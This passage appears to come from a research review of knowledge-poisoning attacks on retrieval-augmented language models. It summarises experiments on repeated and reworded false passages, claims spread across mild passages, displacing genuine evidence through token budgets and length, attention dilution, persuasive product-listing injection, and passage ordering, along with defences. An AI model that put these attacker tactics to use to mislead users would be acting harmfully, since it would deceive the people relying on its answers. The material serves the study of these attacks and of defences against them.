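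The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the results may overstate the effect in systems that reason before answering. Repeating a claim also seems to matter less when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes that Schuster and colleagues tested repetition only as a tiebreaker between conflicting claims. It also cites an experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a retrieved passage word for word did not change the overall correctness of answers. The two findings are compatible, since a second copy has little effect when there is no conflict to resolve. If an attacker leaves correct evidence in the prompt, there is a conflict, and repeating the false claim can affect the answer.

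### Paraphrases instead of copies

In practice, an attacker will rarely plant exact copies. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, GPT-4 wrote each text separately, so filtering out exact duplicates did not change the success rate on any of the three question sets. Rewording may also make the repetition more persuasive, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions.

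The most direct comparison is in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026). Naphade collected 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web passages that argue for one side or the other. Naphade first recorded each model's answer without any passages, then gave the model up to ten passages that all opposed its answer. These passages came from different documents in one condition and were rewordings of a single document in the other.

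Across four models, different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and rewordings changed it in 70% to 77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more effective when the model saw only one or two, but rewordings became more effective as the number grew. Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as if it were consensus.

Some of the difference may be due to how the texts were written. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, whereas the different documents were ordinary web text of uneven quality, and earlier work cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models favour text written by language models. The safer conclusion is that one document, reworded several times, can persuade a model at least as well as several different documents, which is enough for an attacker.

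The models changed their answers much less often when the prompt began with one passage on each side. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of additional rewordings then declined faster than that of additional documents, though smaller models still responded more to rewordings in some cases. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep all genuine passages out of the prompt, because even one that disagrees makes the planted ones less persuasive.

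Naphade reports that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the models were asked to reason only after giving an initial answer, and they may simply have justified it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason before answering.

### News copies and the models that judge them

Copies are common even when nobody is attacking. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. A system that treated every repeated story as an attack would reject much ordinary news.

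The researchers then asked four language models to judge claims about invented people as true or false. For 80 false claims, they wrote supporting reports and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims. The table shows how many each model accepted when given reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labelled as one source |
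|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies had a very large effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, but the model accepted every report that appeared in three different wordings. It may have discounted exact copies as suspicious. When the copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, it accepted only 50% of the reports.

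The last column shows the results after adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The two small models did not change their answers significantly, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim. When Gemini received a table of the reports' origins with no instruction, it accepted 1% of the false claims. This is the study's clearest case of a model using provenance, meaning information about where a report came from.

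Gemini 2.5 Pro still did not count sources correctly. When a note revealed that three reports were really one, the model's belief in the claim should have fallen to about its level after a single report, which was 64%. Instead it fell to zero, and with the same note the model also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. An operator who labels reprints this way could block accurate news as well as false claims.

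The small models' judgments depended on the outlets' names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 of their models, including Llama 3.2 3B, responded to repetition from a single source. The results seem to conflict, but the tasks differed. Their models had to choose between two rival values, while the models here could reject the only claim they were given. An attacker can cover both cases by publishing under several names, which on the open web takes little more than several websites.

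More copies did not always make the attack more effective. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. The researchers did not establish the cause.

Prior knowledge limited the effect of copying. After three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of false claims that contradicted the models' prior knowledge, compared with 90% of those about invented people. It also accepted only 20% of genuine updates to the facts it had knowledge of. Attacks should therefore work better on subjects the model has little knowledge of. They should also work better with plausible errors, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt a wrong answer more often when they already rate it as plausible. If a bridge opened in 1931, for example,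 a model would probably accept 1938 as the opening date more often than 1838.

### An exact measure of double counting

None of these experiments has a precise correct answer for how much weight a repeated report deserves. Partial copies are common in practice. For example, two newspapers that rely on the same press release may each add some checking of their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) constructs problems in which a short program can calculate the right weight.

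In each problem, a hidden fact was either 0 or 1. Two sources issued three reports each, and every report was correct with probability 0.65. The researchers varied the dependence δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, reports from the same source erred independently, and at δ = 1 they were equivalent to copies. The prompt gave the reliability, the dependence and the source of every report, and the model had to give the probability that the fact was 1.

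The table shows the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

One report with a reliability of 0.65 favours a claim by about 1.9 to 1 (0.65 divided by 0.35). Three full copies of that report should leave the odds unchanged, but Haiku's weight of 2.91 raises them to about 6 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave weights within 0.002 of the correct value at both intermediate levels. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed close to the prior probability and gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single one deserves.

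Opus and Sol ran with some reasoning enabled, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, so the comparison can't show whether the stronger models are better at weighing evidence or did better because reasoning let them work through the arithmetic.

Shao and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. They measured error as the squared distance between the model's probability and the correct one. For full copies, the instruction reduced Haiku's average error by 0.030. For independent reports that shared a label, it increased the error by about the same amount, because it discarded evidence that Haiku should have used. Opus and Sol followed the instruction precisely, and their error on independent reports rose by 0.044.

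The results for Opus and Sol are encouraging, but their prompts stated that the passages had a common origin. An attacker would hide this, and could give the passages different wording and publishers. The experiment shows that current models can discount dependence when the prompt describes it, which is a separate skill from detecting it. The gap is visible in Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, which accepted all the false claims supported by three differently worded passages, but only 36% when a note identified the passages as rewrites of one story.

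### Spreading a claim over several mild passages

In the attacks described so far, each planted passage states the false claim in full. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested an attack that spreads support for the false answer across five passages. Each is a paragraph of about 120 words in a neutral reference style, and by default only about 24 of those words support the false answer. One passage might emphasise details that make the answer more plausible, while another treats it as background knowledge. Only one is meant to support it fairly explicitly, and none mentions the correct answer.

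The researchers ran the attack on 108 configurations, which combined two question sets, three retrievers, three values of *k*, three arrangements of databases and two language models. They then used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on attack success.

| Change to the system | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoning both databases instead of one | +11.0 points |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
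| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 points |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |

The effect of *k* that Pereira and colleagues found is consistent with PoisonedRAG, where retrieving more text weakened the attack only once *k* exceeded five. Both studies planted five texts per question, so up to that number a larger *k* lets in more of the attacker's passages. Pereira and colleagues never retrieved more than five.

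Pereira and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the accumulation of weak signals. This is plausible, but a larger *k* also makes the system more likely to retrieve the one fairly explicit passage. The regression can't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing all five passages with the explicit one alone would be a better test.

Adding a second, clean database with the same documents gave the genuine passages another chance to appear, and attack success fell by 8.4 points. The protection seems to come from the ratio of genuine to planted text, since the clean copy contained no new evidence. Poisoning the second database as well raised attack success by 11.0 points, leaving it only 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. A company therefore gains little from storing its handbook in two databases if an attacker can write to both.

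The attacker's main advantage is that no single passage looks especially suspicious. Pereira and colleagues scored each planted document for visible signs of poisoning and found far fewer than in an earlier attack that stated its claim directly. But most of the score depends on explicit mentions of the false answer, so passages designed to mention it less were bound to score lower. The score also doesn't measure how often a human reviewer or a different detector would miss these passages.

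## Long documents, token budgets and the share of attention

An attacker can write one long document instead of planting several short passages that agree. Palanisamy and colleagues call this length domination, a name that covers two separate claims. The first is that long text uses up the token budget, so genuine passages never reach the model. The second is that a large amount of text outweighs the genuine passages that do reach the model. The first claim follows from arithmetic. Researchers have studied the second extensively and disagree about whether length does any harm by itself.

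### Using up the token budget

Suppose the attacker in the bridge example writes one passage of 1,700 tokens that dates the opening to 1938, and the retriever ranks it first. That leaves 300 tokens of the 2,000-token budget, and passage A needs 400. Under the stop rule, packing ends there. Under the skip rule, the system tries B, C and D, but they are also 400 tokens long. In both cases the prompt contains one statement of 1938 and no genuine text. The cut rule adds the first 300 tokens of A, so the prompt includes the true date only if it appears in that part of the passage.

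In the previous section it took five short passages to remove both statements of 1931. One long passage can do the same, but only if its rank and length are both right:

| Misleading passage | Stop rule | Skip rule | Cut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 tokens, ranked first | Misleading passage only | Misleading passage only | Misleading passage, opening 300 tokens of A |
| 1,700 tokens, ranked second | A only | A, B, C and D | A, opening 1,600 tokens of the misleading passage |
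| 2,100 tokens, ranked first | Nothing | A, B, C and D | Opening 2,000 tokens of the misleading passage |

If A ranks first, it leaves 1,600 tokens, 100 too few for the misleading passage, so the attack fails completely under the stop and skip rules. A passage of 2,100 tokens is too long for the budget even when it ranks first. The skip rule omits it, while the stop rule produces a prompt with no retrieved text, and the model has to answer from its training.

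To exclude all genuine text under the stop and skip rules, the passage has to rank first and be between 1,601 and 2,000 tokens long. An outsider would rarely know the budget that precisely. Long passages are also less likely to rank first, because retrievers tend to rank short text higher. The attacker would therefore have to keep the whole passage close to the question.

### How one document supplies many passages

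Most systems split documents before they index them, so a passage of 1,700 tokens may never exist. OpenAI's default settings (800-token passages with a 400-token overlap) would split this document into four passages, covering tokens 1–800, 401–1,200, 801–1,600 and 1,201–1,700. Suppose all four outrank A, in that order. The first two take 1,600 tokens and leave exactly enough for A. Under the skip rule, the system skips the other two and includes A, so the prompt again contains one statement of 1931. The stop and cut rules still exclude A.

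Splitting also helps the attacker because the passages overlap. A sentence at token 600 belongs to two of them, so a single mention of 1938 can appear twice in the prompt, and repetition often makes a model more likely to accept a claim.

With the same settings, a document of 8,400 tokens produces 20 passages, the default limit for OpenAI's file search, so in principle it could supply all 16,000 tokens of retrieved text. Each of its passages would have to outrank every genuine one, so every part of the document would have to address the question. The CRCP attack by Nie and colleagues does this by making the false claim in full in each part, which turns length domination into semantic saturation from a single source.

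### The shortage of direct tests

Published tests of budget or truncation attacks are hard to find. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes the nearest attack in the literature, in which planted documents make a model use more tokens while its answers stay correct. This raises the operator's costs without misleading the user.

Tests without an attacker suggest what displacement would do. Bala compared two packing methods on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require several documents. One method included 5.4 percentage points more of the needed documents, but the answer appeared in the packed prompt slightly less often, and the model's answers did not improve. On HotpotQA, Bala compressed the passages to fit the budget instead of choosing among them. Exact matches with the reference answer were 23%, compared with 31% for ordinary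 packing in rank order, because compression destroyed the wording of some answers. An attacker therefore only needs the system to drop the sentence with the answer, even if the rest of the genuine document stays in the prompt.

A fairly simple test could directly measure how much evidence a planted long document displaces. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records whether the retriever found the right source for each question, and whether the answer then appeared in the packed text, under a budget of 452 tokens. The test would compare these records for the same questions with and without the planted document.

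Text can also be lost after packing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), many model APIs, the interfaces through which software sends prompts, shorten an over-long prompt by dropping tokens from its beginning or middle, without reporting an error. An operator who does not count tokens before sending a prompt could therefore lose genuine passages that the packing step had included.

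A larger budget makes displacement harder. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini with different token budgets on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Answers were graded by F1, which scores word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. With ordinary retrieval, F1 rose from 15.1 at 1,500 tokens to 18.8 at 10,000 and 19.5 at 40,000. The last 30,000 tokens improved the answers only slightly, but a 1,700-token passage would take up only about 4% of the 40,000-token budget. The genuine passages would then share the prompt with much more text, so the result would depend on how the model divides its attention.

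### How attention divides between evidence and other text

A language model combines information from different parts of the prompt through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current computation. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and tokens with larger shares contribute more to the result. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share left for the evidence as

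a* = e^(s*) / ( e^(s*) + Σ_j e^(s_j) )

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over the scores s_j of everything else in the prompt.

Suppose the evidence has a score of 4, and the prompt also contains 1,000 neutral tokens with a score of −4 each. The evidence contributes e^4, or about 54.6, and the neutral tokens together contribute 1,000 × e^(−4), or about 18.3. The evidence therefore receives 54.6 / 72.9, or about 0.75, of the attention. If three rival claims with a score of 4 each replace the neutral tokens, the evidence receives only 0.25.

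When N competitors all score lower than the evidence by the same margin Δ, the formula simplifies to

a* = 1 / ( 1 + N e^(−Δ) )

The neutral tokens in the example score 8 lower than the evidence, so about 2,980 (e^8) of them would be needed to halve the evidence's share of attention. A single competing token with the same score as the evidence would also halve it.

Length can still matter under this formula. With a margin of 8, 32,000 neutral tokens would leave the evidence only 0.09 of the attention, compared with 0.84 at a margin of 12. How much an attacker gains from padding therefore depends on how low the model scores irrelevant text, and only experiments can show that. Real models also have many attention heads, each with its own scores, and a piece of evidence covers several tokens.

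### Evidence that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model gets worse at a task simply because the prompt is longer. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to about 30,000 tokens of filler in between. To check whether the model could still find the evidence and question, they had it recite both word for word in a separate test.

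In a test with essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B received 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 30,000 tokens, it recited 970 of the problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%, so finding the evidence and using it were evidently different abilities.

Du and colleagues padded prompts with whitespace instead of essays, which might distract a model. Llama and Mistral 7B still did worse on every task at 30,000 tokens, by 7% to 48%. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the losses but did not remove them.

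The commercial models held up better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most about 3 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 points on GSM8K. Claude's results are hard to interpret because the published table gives identical figures for two unrelated tasks, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

### Neutral filler against rival claims

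Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler task. Each prompt contained a sentence that gave the secret code of an everyday thing, such as a river, and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the prompt's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text was more sentences in the same format, some of which gave a different code for the same thing.

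At every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly with neutral text and 11% to 21% with competing sentences. Three other small models also did well with neutral text at the lengths Liu tested, while a fourth, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from rival codes for the same thing. Across five models, accuracy was 97% to 100% in prompts without a rival code and 25% to 52% in prompts with at least one. Sentences that shared only the format had very little effect.

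Liu measured loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct code became when the surrounding text was added. A loss of 0.69 means the code's probability halved. The table shows the average loss for Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2,048 tokens and the loss expected from a model that splits its probability evenly among all the codes given for the same thing.

| Rival codes in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
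|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 or more |

The even split matters because nothing in the prompt marks one code as correct. A model that sees two codes for the river can only guess, so part of the loss is unavoidable. The measured loss is higher, but that doesn't prove rivals receive more than an even share. A model that confidently picks one code at random would also have a higher average loss than one that splits its probability evenly.

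When the sources look equally reliable, an attacker's false claim puts a model in much the same position as this test does. The test therefore represents the attack reasonably well, but it doesn't represent a system with good grounds for trusting one source over another. The long prompts are also extreme, with an average of about 50 rival codes in the competing version at 32,000 tokens.

Liu also measured attention directly, using the heads that focused most on the evidence in a short prompt. Depending on the model, the evidence received 0.51 to 0.77 of these heads' attention in short prompts, but only 0.17 to 0.31 among competing sentences. These values are close to the 0.75 and 0.25 in the worked example. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply.

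Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. In prompts without rivals, the share of attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so these results show only a correlation.

### The dispute over masking

Liu objects mainly to another of Du and colleagues' arguments for the effect of length. Du and colleagues masked the filler, which hides it from the model's attention but leaves the position numbers unchanged. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in a short prompt, but the two were up to 30,000 positions apart. At that distance, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral still fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

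Liu repeated this test on MMLU with two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found a similar fall of 11 to 18 points. In the secret-code task, however, masking the filler lowered accuracy more than leaving it visible. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 52% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of masked numbers, and nearly all of them with the same numbers visible. If the amount of text were the problem, hiding it should not lower accuracy further. Liu argues that masking creates long gaps in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training.

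The choice of whitespace turns out to matter too. On MMLU with 4,096 tokens of filler, the same small model scored:

- 59.1% with no filler;
- 57.5% with visible neutral text;
- 53.9% with the filler masked;
- 36.0% with visible whitespace.

Du and colleagues chose whitespace as filler because they expected it to distract the model least, but it was by far the most harmful kind in Liu's test.

These results weaken the evidence from masking and whitespace, but they don't explain the losses with essays, which are ordinary text. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length alone may still harm a model's reasoning. Neutral text seems to do very little harm when a model has to look up a stated fact, which is the task in most poisoning experiments. An attacker who wants to outweigh evidence already in the prompt would probably do better to add another false claim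 than several pages of padding.

The evidence on both sides comes mainly from small models. Liu's secret-code task used no model with more than 3 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Du and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

### Tests with real passages

Random numbers and secret codes are very different from retrieved documents. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with real text from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Every full prompt contained 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which held the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the closest matches from a keyword search. Another version replaced 15 of those 19 with passages that ranked far lower in the search. They removed any competitor that contained the correct answer. The table gives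 the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Answer snippet alone | With 19 close matches | With 4 close matches and 15 distant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The prompts in the last two columns are almost equally long, so the columns differ in how closely the passages compete. Replacing 15 close matches restored 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. Qwen regained 4.5 of the 29.5 points it had lost, a change too small to be statistically reliable, but its responses contained the answer significantly more often. Competition between passages therefore has an effect that prompt length can't explain.

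Most of the loss remained, though, and the experiment can't show why. The four close matches still in the prompt may have caused most of the damage, as the first rival did in Liu's test. Alternatively, 19 additional passages may be harmful whatever they contain. Repeating the experiment with 19 distant passages would help to settle this.

The effect also depended on snippet length. With 80-word snippets, 19 close matches reduced Qwen's exact answers only from 31.0% to 29.5%, and replacing them did not help. Repantis and colleagues suggest that a longer snippet keeps more of the text that supports the answer. Genuine passages on the same subject may therefore do little harm if the answer appears with enough of its context. None of these passages was written to give a false answer, so planted ones could do more damage.

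### A million tokens of competing documents

The steepest decline occurs when the prompt contains an entire document collection. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, put between 500 and 10,000 documents in a prompt and asked the model to name the one that answered a question. They trained a small model, BlockSearch, for this task and an ordinary retriever on the same data. The table shows results on MS MARCO.

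| Documents in the prompt | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document's share of attention output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| BlockSearch names the correct document | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary retriever ranks it first | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

The first row shows the share of attention output that came from the correct document, measured at the layer where the model settles on its answer. The total output shrank by only about a third, so information from other documents had replaced most of what came from the correct one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range.

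The number of close competitors per question grew even faster than the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence against long prompts than it looks. With all 10,000 documents in the prompt, each of the 400 questions had 24 closely competing documents. The smallest version kept all 400 correct documents and added 100 others at random, so each question had on average about 0.25 of its own competitors in the prompt. Between the smallest version and the largest, the prompt became 20 times longer, while the number of close competitors per question rose almost a hundredfold.

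The ordinary retriever helps to separate the two effects because adding documents doesn't change the score it gives to any other document. It still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, so competition alone could account for most of Gemini's decline. BlockSearch fell further, to almost zero, and dilution of attention seems to have contributed to the extra loss. When Gollapudi and colleagues restricted the later layers to the 256 documents that an earlier layer had scored highest, BlockSearch recovered to 18.8%, close to the retriever. This is better evidence of a causal link than Liu's correlation because they changed the attention and the answers improved. However, they had trained BlockSearch with only 256 documents at a time, so the largest prompts were far larger than those it was trained on.

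Dilution also appears in prompts of ordinary size. A separate group, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, measured how much a finished answer depends on each document. They kept the answer y fixed, removed one document d from the set C, and calculated how much less likely the answer became per token:

a(d) = (1/|y|) [ log p(y | q, C) − log p(y | q, C without d) ]

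A document counted as used when its share of the total value passed a threshold. As the number of documents grew, the share that the model used fell with an elasticity of −0.68. Doubling the number of documents therefore reduces the share used by about 38%, while the number used rises by about 25%. The estimate varied between −0.43 and −0.67 with the amount of repeated information in the documents. No prompt exceeded 5,500 tokens, well within the models' limits.

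Some of this decline is natural, though Liu and colleagues describe it as a basic limit on attention. If a question needs two documents, even a perfect reader should use a smaller share of the documents when 20 more are added. A model that always used the same number of documents would have an elasticity of −1. The dilution affects planted documents as well as genuine ones, so an attacker gains no obvious advantage from adding irrelevant material.

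### Longer product listings

Experiments on product rankings offer the closest test of what an attacker gains from length. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rank ten products for a shopping query, while an attacker added persuasive text to one listing. The attacker used an existing method, CORE, which revises the text until the product ranks first or five rounds have passed. The median attacked listing was 4,444 characters long, compared with 1,240 for honest listings.

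Yu and colleagues tested two types of attack on each of 240 Amazon queries, and the promoted product reached the top three 50.6% of the time. When they cut the attacked listings to at most the length of an honest one, success fell to between 17.5% and 19.0%, depending on how they made the cuts. The shortened attacks still had some effect, since the same products reached the top three in only about 7% of Amazon queries without an attack.

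Shortening removed content as well as length, so the fall in success rate doesn't show that length alone made the original attacks work. Two of the three versions divided the space equally between the product description and the injected text. The other gave the injected text 90% of the space and had the lowest success rate, 17.5%, perhaps because it left so little of the description. With longer text, an attacker can make a fuller argument and still keep the description.

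Length is also an obvious sign of these attacks. Flagging listings over 3,437 characters caught 87% of one type of attack and 80% of the other, and wrongly flagged 1.1% of honest listings. SCI-Defense uses a language model to score each listing for five persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and attacks on named competitors, and moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 90% and 96% of the two types, respectively, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest listings.

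The length check became useless once the attackers kept to a normal length. SCI-Defense still scored the shortened attacks higher than honest listings in most comparisons, but few attacks reached its threshold. With the defence in place, the shortened attacks still succeeded 14.8% to 18.5% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also tried cutting every description to 500 characters before ranking. This reduced the success rate of 240 full-length attacks from 48.7% to 5.0%, but it pushed 4.5% of legitimate products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Cutting every document this short would do more harm in a question-answering system, because the removed text may contain the answer.

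## Does the order of documents in the prompt matter?

A system has to put the passages it has chosen into the prompt in some order. The simplest choice is to keep the ranked order and put the question after the last passage, which places the highest-scoring passage first and the lowest-scoring one next to the question. Some systems reverse the list so that the highest-scoring passage is closest to the question.

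Suppose the attacker in the bridge example plants one 400-token passage that scores 0.79. In rank order, the prompt contains the planted passage, then A, B, C and D. In reverse order, it contains D, C, B and A, then the planted passage. The planted passage is at one end in both cases, and B, which gives the true date, is in the middle. If a model makes better use of text at the ends of a prompt, the top-ranked passage has an advantage in either order.

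### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that models favour the ends of the prompt comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). They gave models 2,655 real search questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the highest-ranked passages that did not. They then moved the answer passage up and down the list.

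Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and fell sharply when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only that passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When given 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the worst positions, it did worse than with none.

Putting the question both before and after the passages barely affected this pattern in question answering. The same change made models almost perfect at a simpler task, looking up one entry in a long list of random strings.

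These models are all long out of date, and later work suggests that the U shape is not a fixed property of language models. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the shape to training that rarely teaches models to expect crucial information at any position. Training Mistral 7B on questions about short segments within long texts greatly reduced the drop in performance for information in the middle.

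*HELMET* (2024) tested newer models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, with the answer at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end. Some Llama models still favoured the beginning, but in long prompts, performance was often better with the answer in the middle than at the start. So an attacker can't assume that the start of the prompt is a good place for a misleading document.

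### Position effects in ordinary retrieval

Moving one answer passage through a list is a controlled test, and real retrieved sets are messier. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, asked how much position matters when a retriever chooses the passages. They began by measuring how distracting a passage is when it does not answer the question:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(no response | q, p)

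The researchers gave the model a question and a passage, with an instruction to decline if the passage did not contain an answer. DE is the probability that the model answers anyway. They called a passage a hard distractor if its DE was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2.

For over 60% of questions, the top ten passages from a vector-based retriever included at least one hard distractor. Better retrievers found a larger number of relevant passages but also more distracting ones, since both closely match the question.

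The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B when given five passages, one of which was relevant. The other four were weak distractors, except in the last two rows, where one of them was a hard distractor.

| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| In 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
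| In 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Without a hard distractor, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, wherever it was. The distractor's position mattered less than its presence. Moving it from third to fifth place lowered accuracy by another 2.3 points when the relevant passage was first or second, but raised it by 0.8 points when the relevant passage was fourth.

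Cuconasu and colleagues then took the retriever's actual top five passages and compared five orders: rank order, reverse order, random order, and two orders based on the positions each model had favoured in the controlled tests. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B varied more, from 68.5% in rank order to 71.7% in the order designed to favour relevant passages. None of the other orders scored significantly higher or lower than random order.

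The controlled tests overstate how much order matters because they guarantee exactly one relevant passage. A real retrieved set may contain none, so that no order can help, or several, so that one is often well placed anyway. Hard distractors also tend to rank near the top. Putting top-ranked passages in the best positions therefore helps both relevant and distracting passages, and the two effects roughly cancel.

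That cancellation applies to average accuracy over many questions, but an attacker cares about one passage. In the controlled tests, a hard distractor had a DE of 36–44% at the beginning or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle. A planted passage could therefore still benefit from being near the beginning or end, even in a system whose overall accuracy doesn't depend on order. The study used only five or ten passages at a time, and position may matter more in longer prompts.

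### Moving the misleading passage

Four studies of attacks have varied the position of a planted passage, the earliest two in 2025. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence based on reranking, planted one PoisonedRAG text among five retrieved passages. It tested the text where the retriever had ranked it, usually first, and in the middle, both with and without the question that PoisonedRAG puts at the front of its texts. The table gives attack success rates.

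| Planted text | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question, as retrieved | 59% | 56% | 48% | 54.3% |
| With the question, in the middle | 59% | 54% | 37% | 50.0% |
| Without the question, as retrieved | 66% | 61% | 51% | 59.3% |
| Without the question, in the middle | 63% | 51% | 34% | 49.3% |

Moving the text to the middle reduced average attack success by 4.3 points with the question and by 10 points without it. Most of the drop came from MS MARCO, and the effect on HotpotQA was close to zero. The attack still succeeded about half the time from the middle position.

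Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, ran a larger test on Natural Questions. They put one planted passage at the start of the list, at the end next to the question, or at a random position. The paper is mainly about a defence, but it also reports attack success rates for undefended models, which the table averages over three retrievers and over lists of five and ten passages.

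| Model | Start | Random place | End, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 47.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 57.7% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7% | 53.2% | 57.3% |

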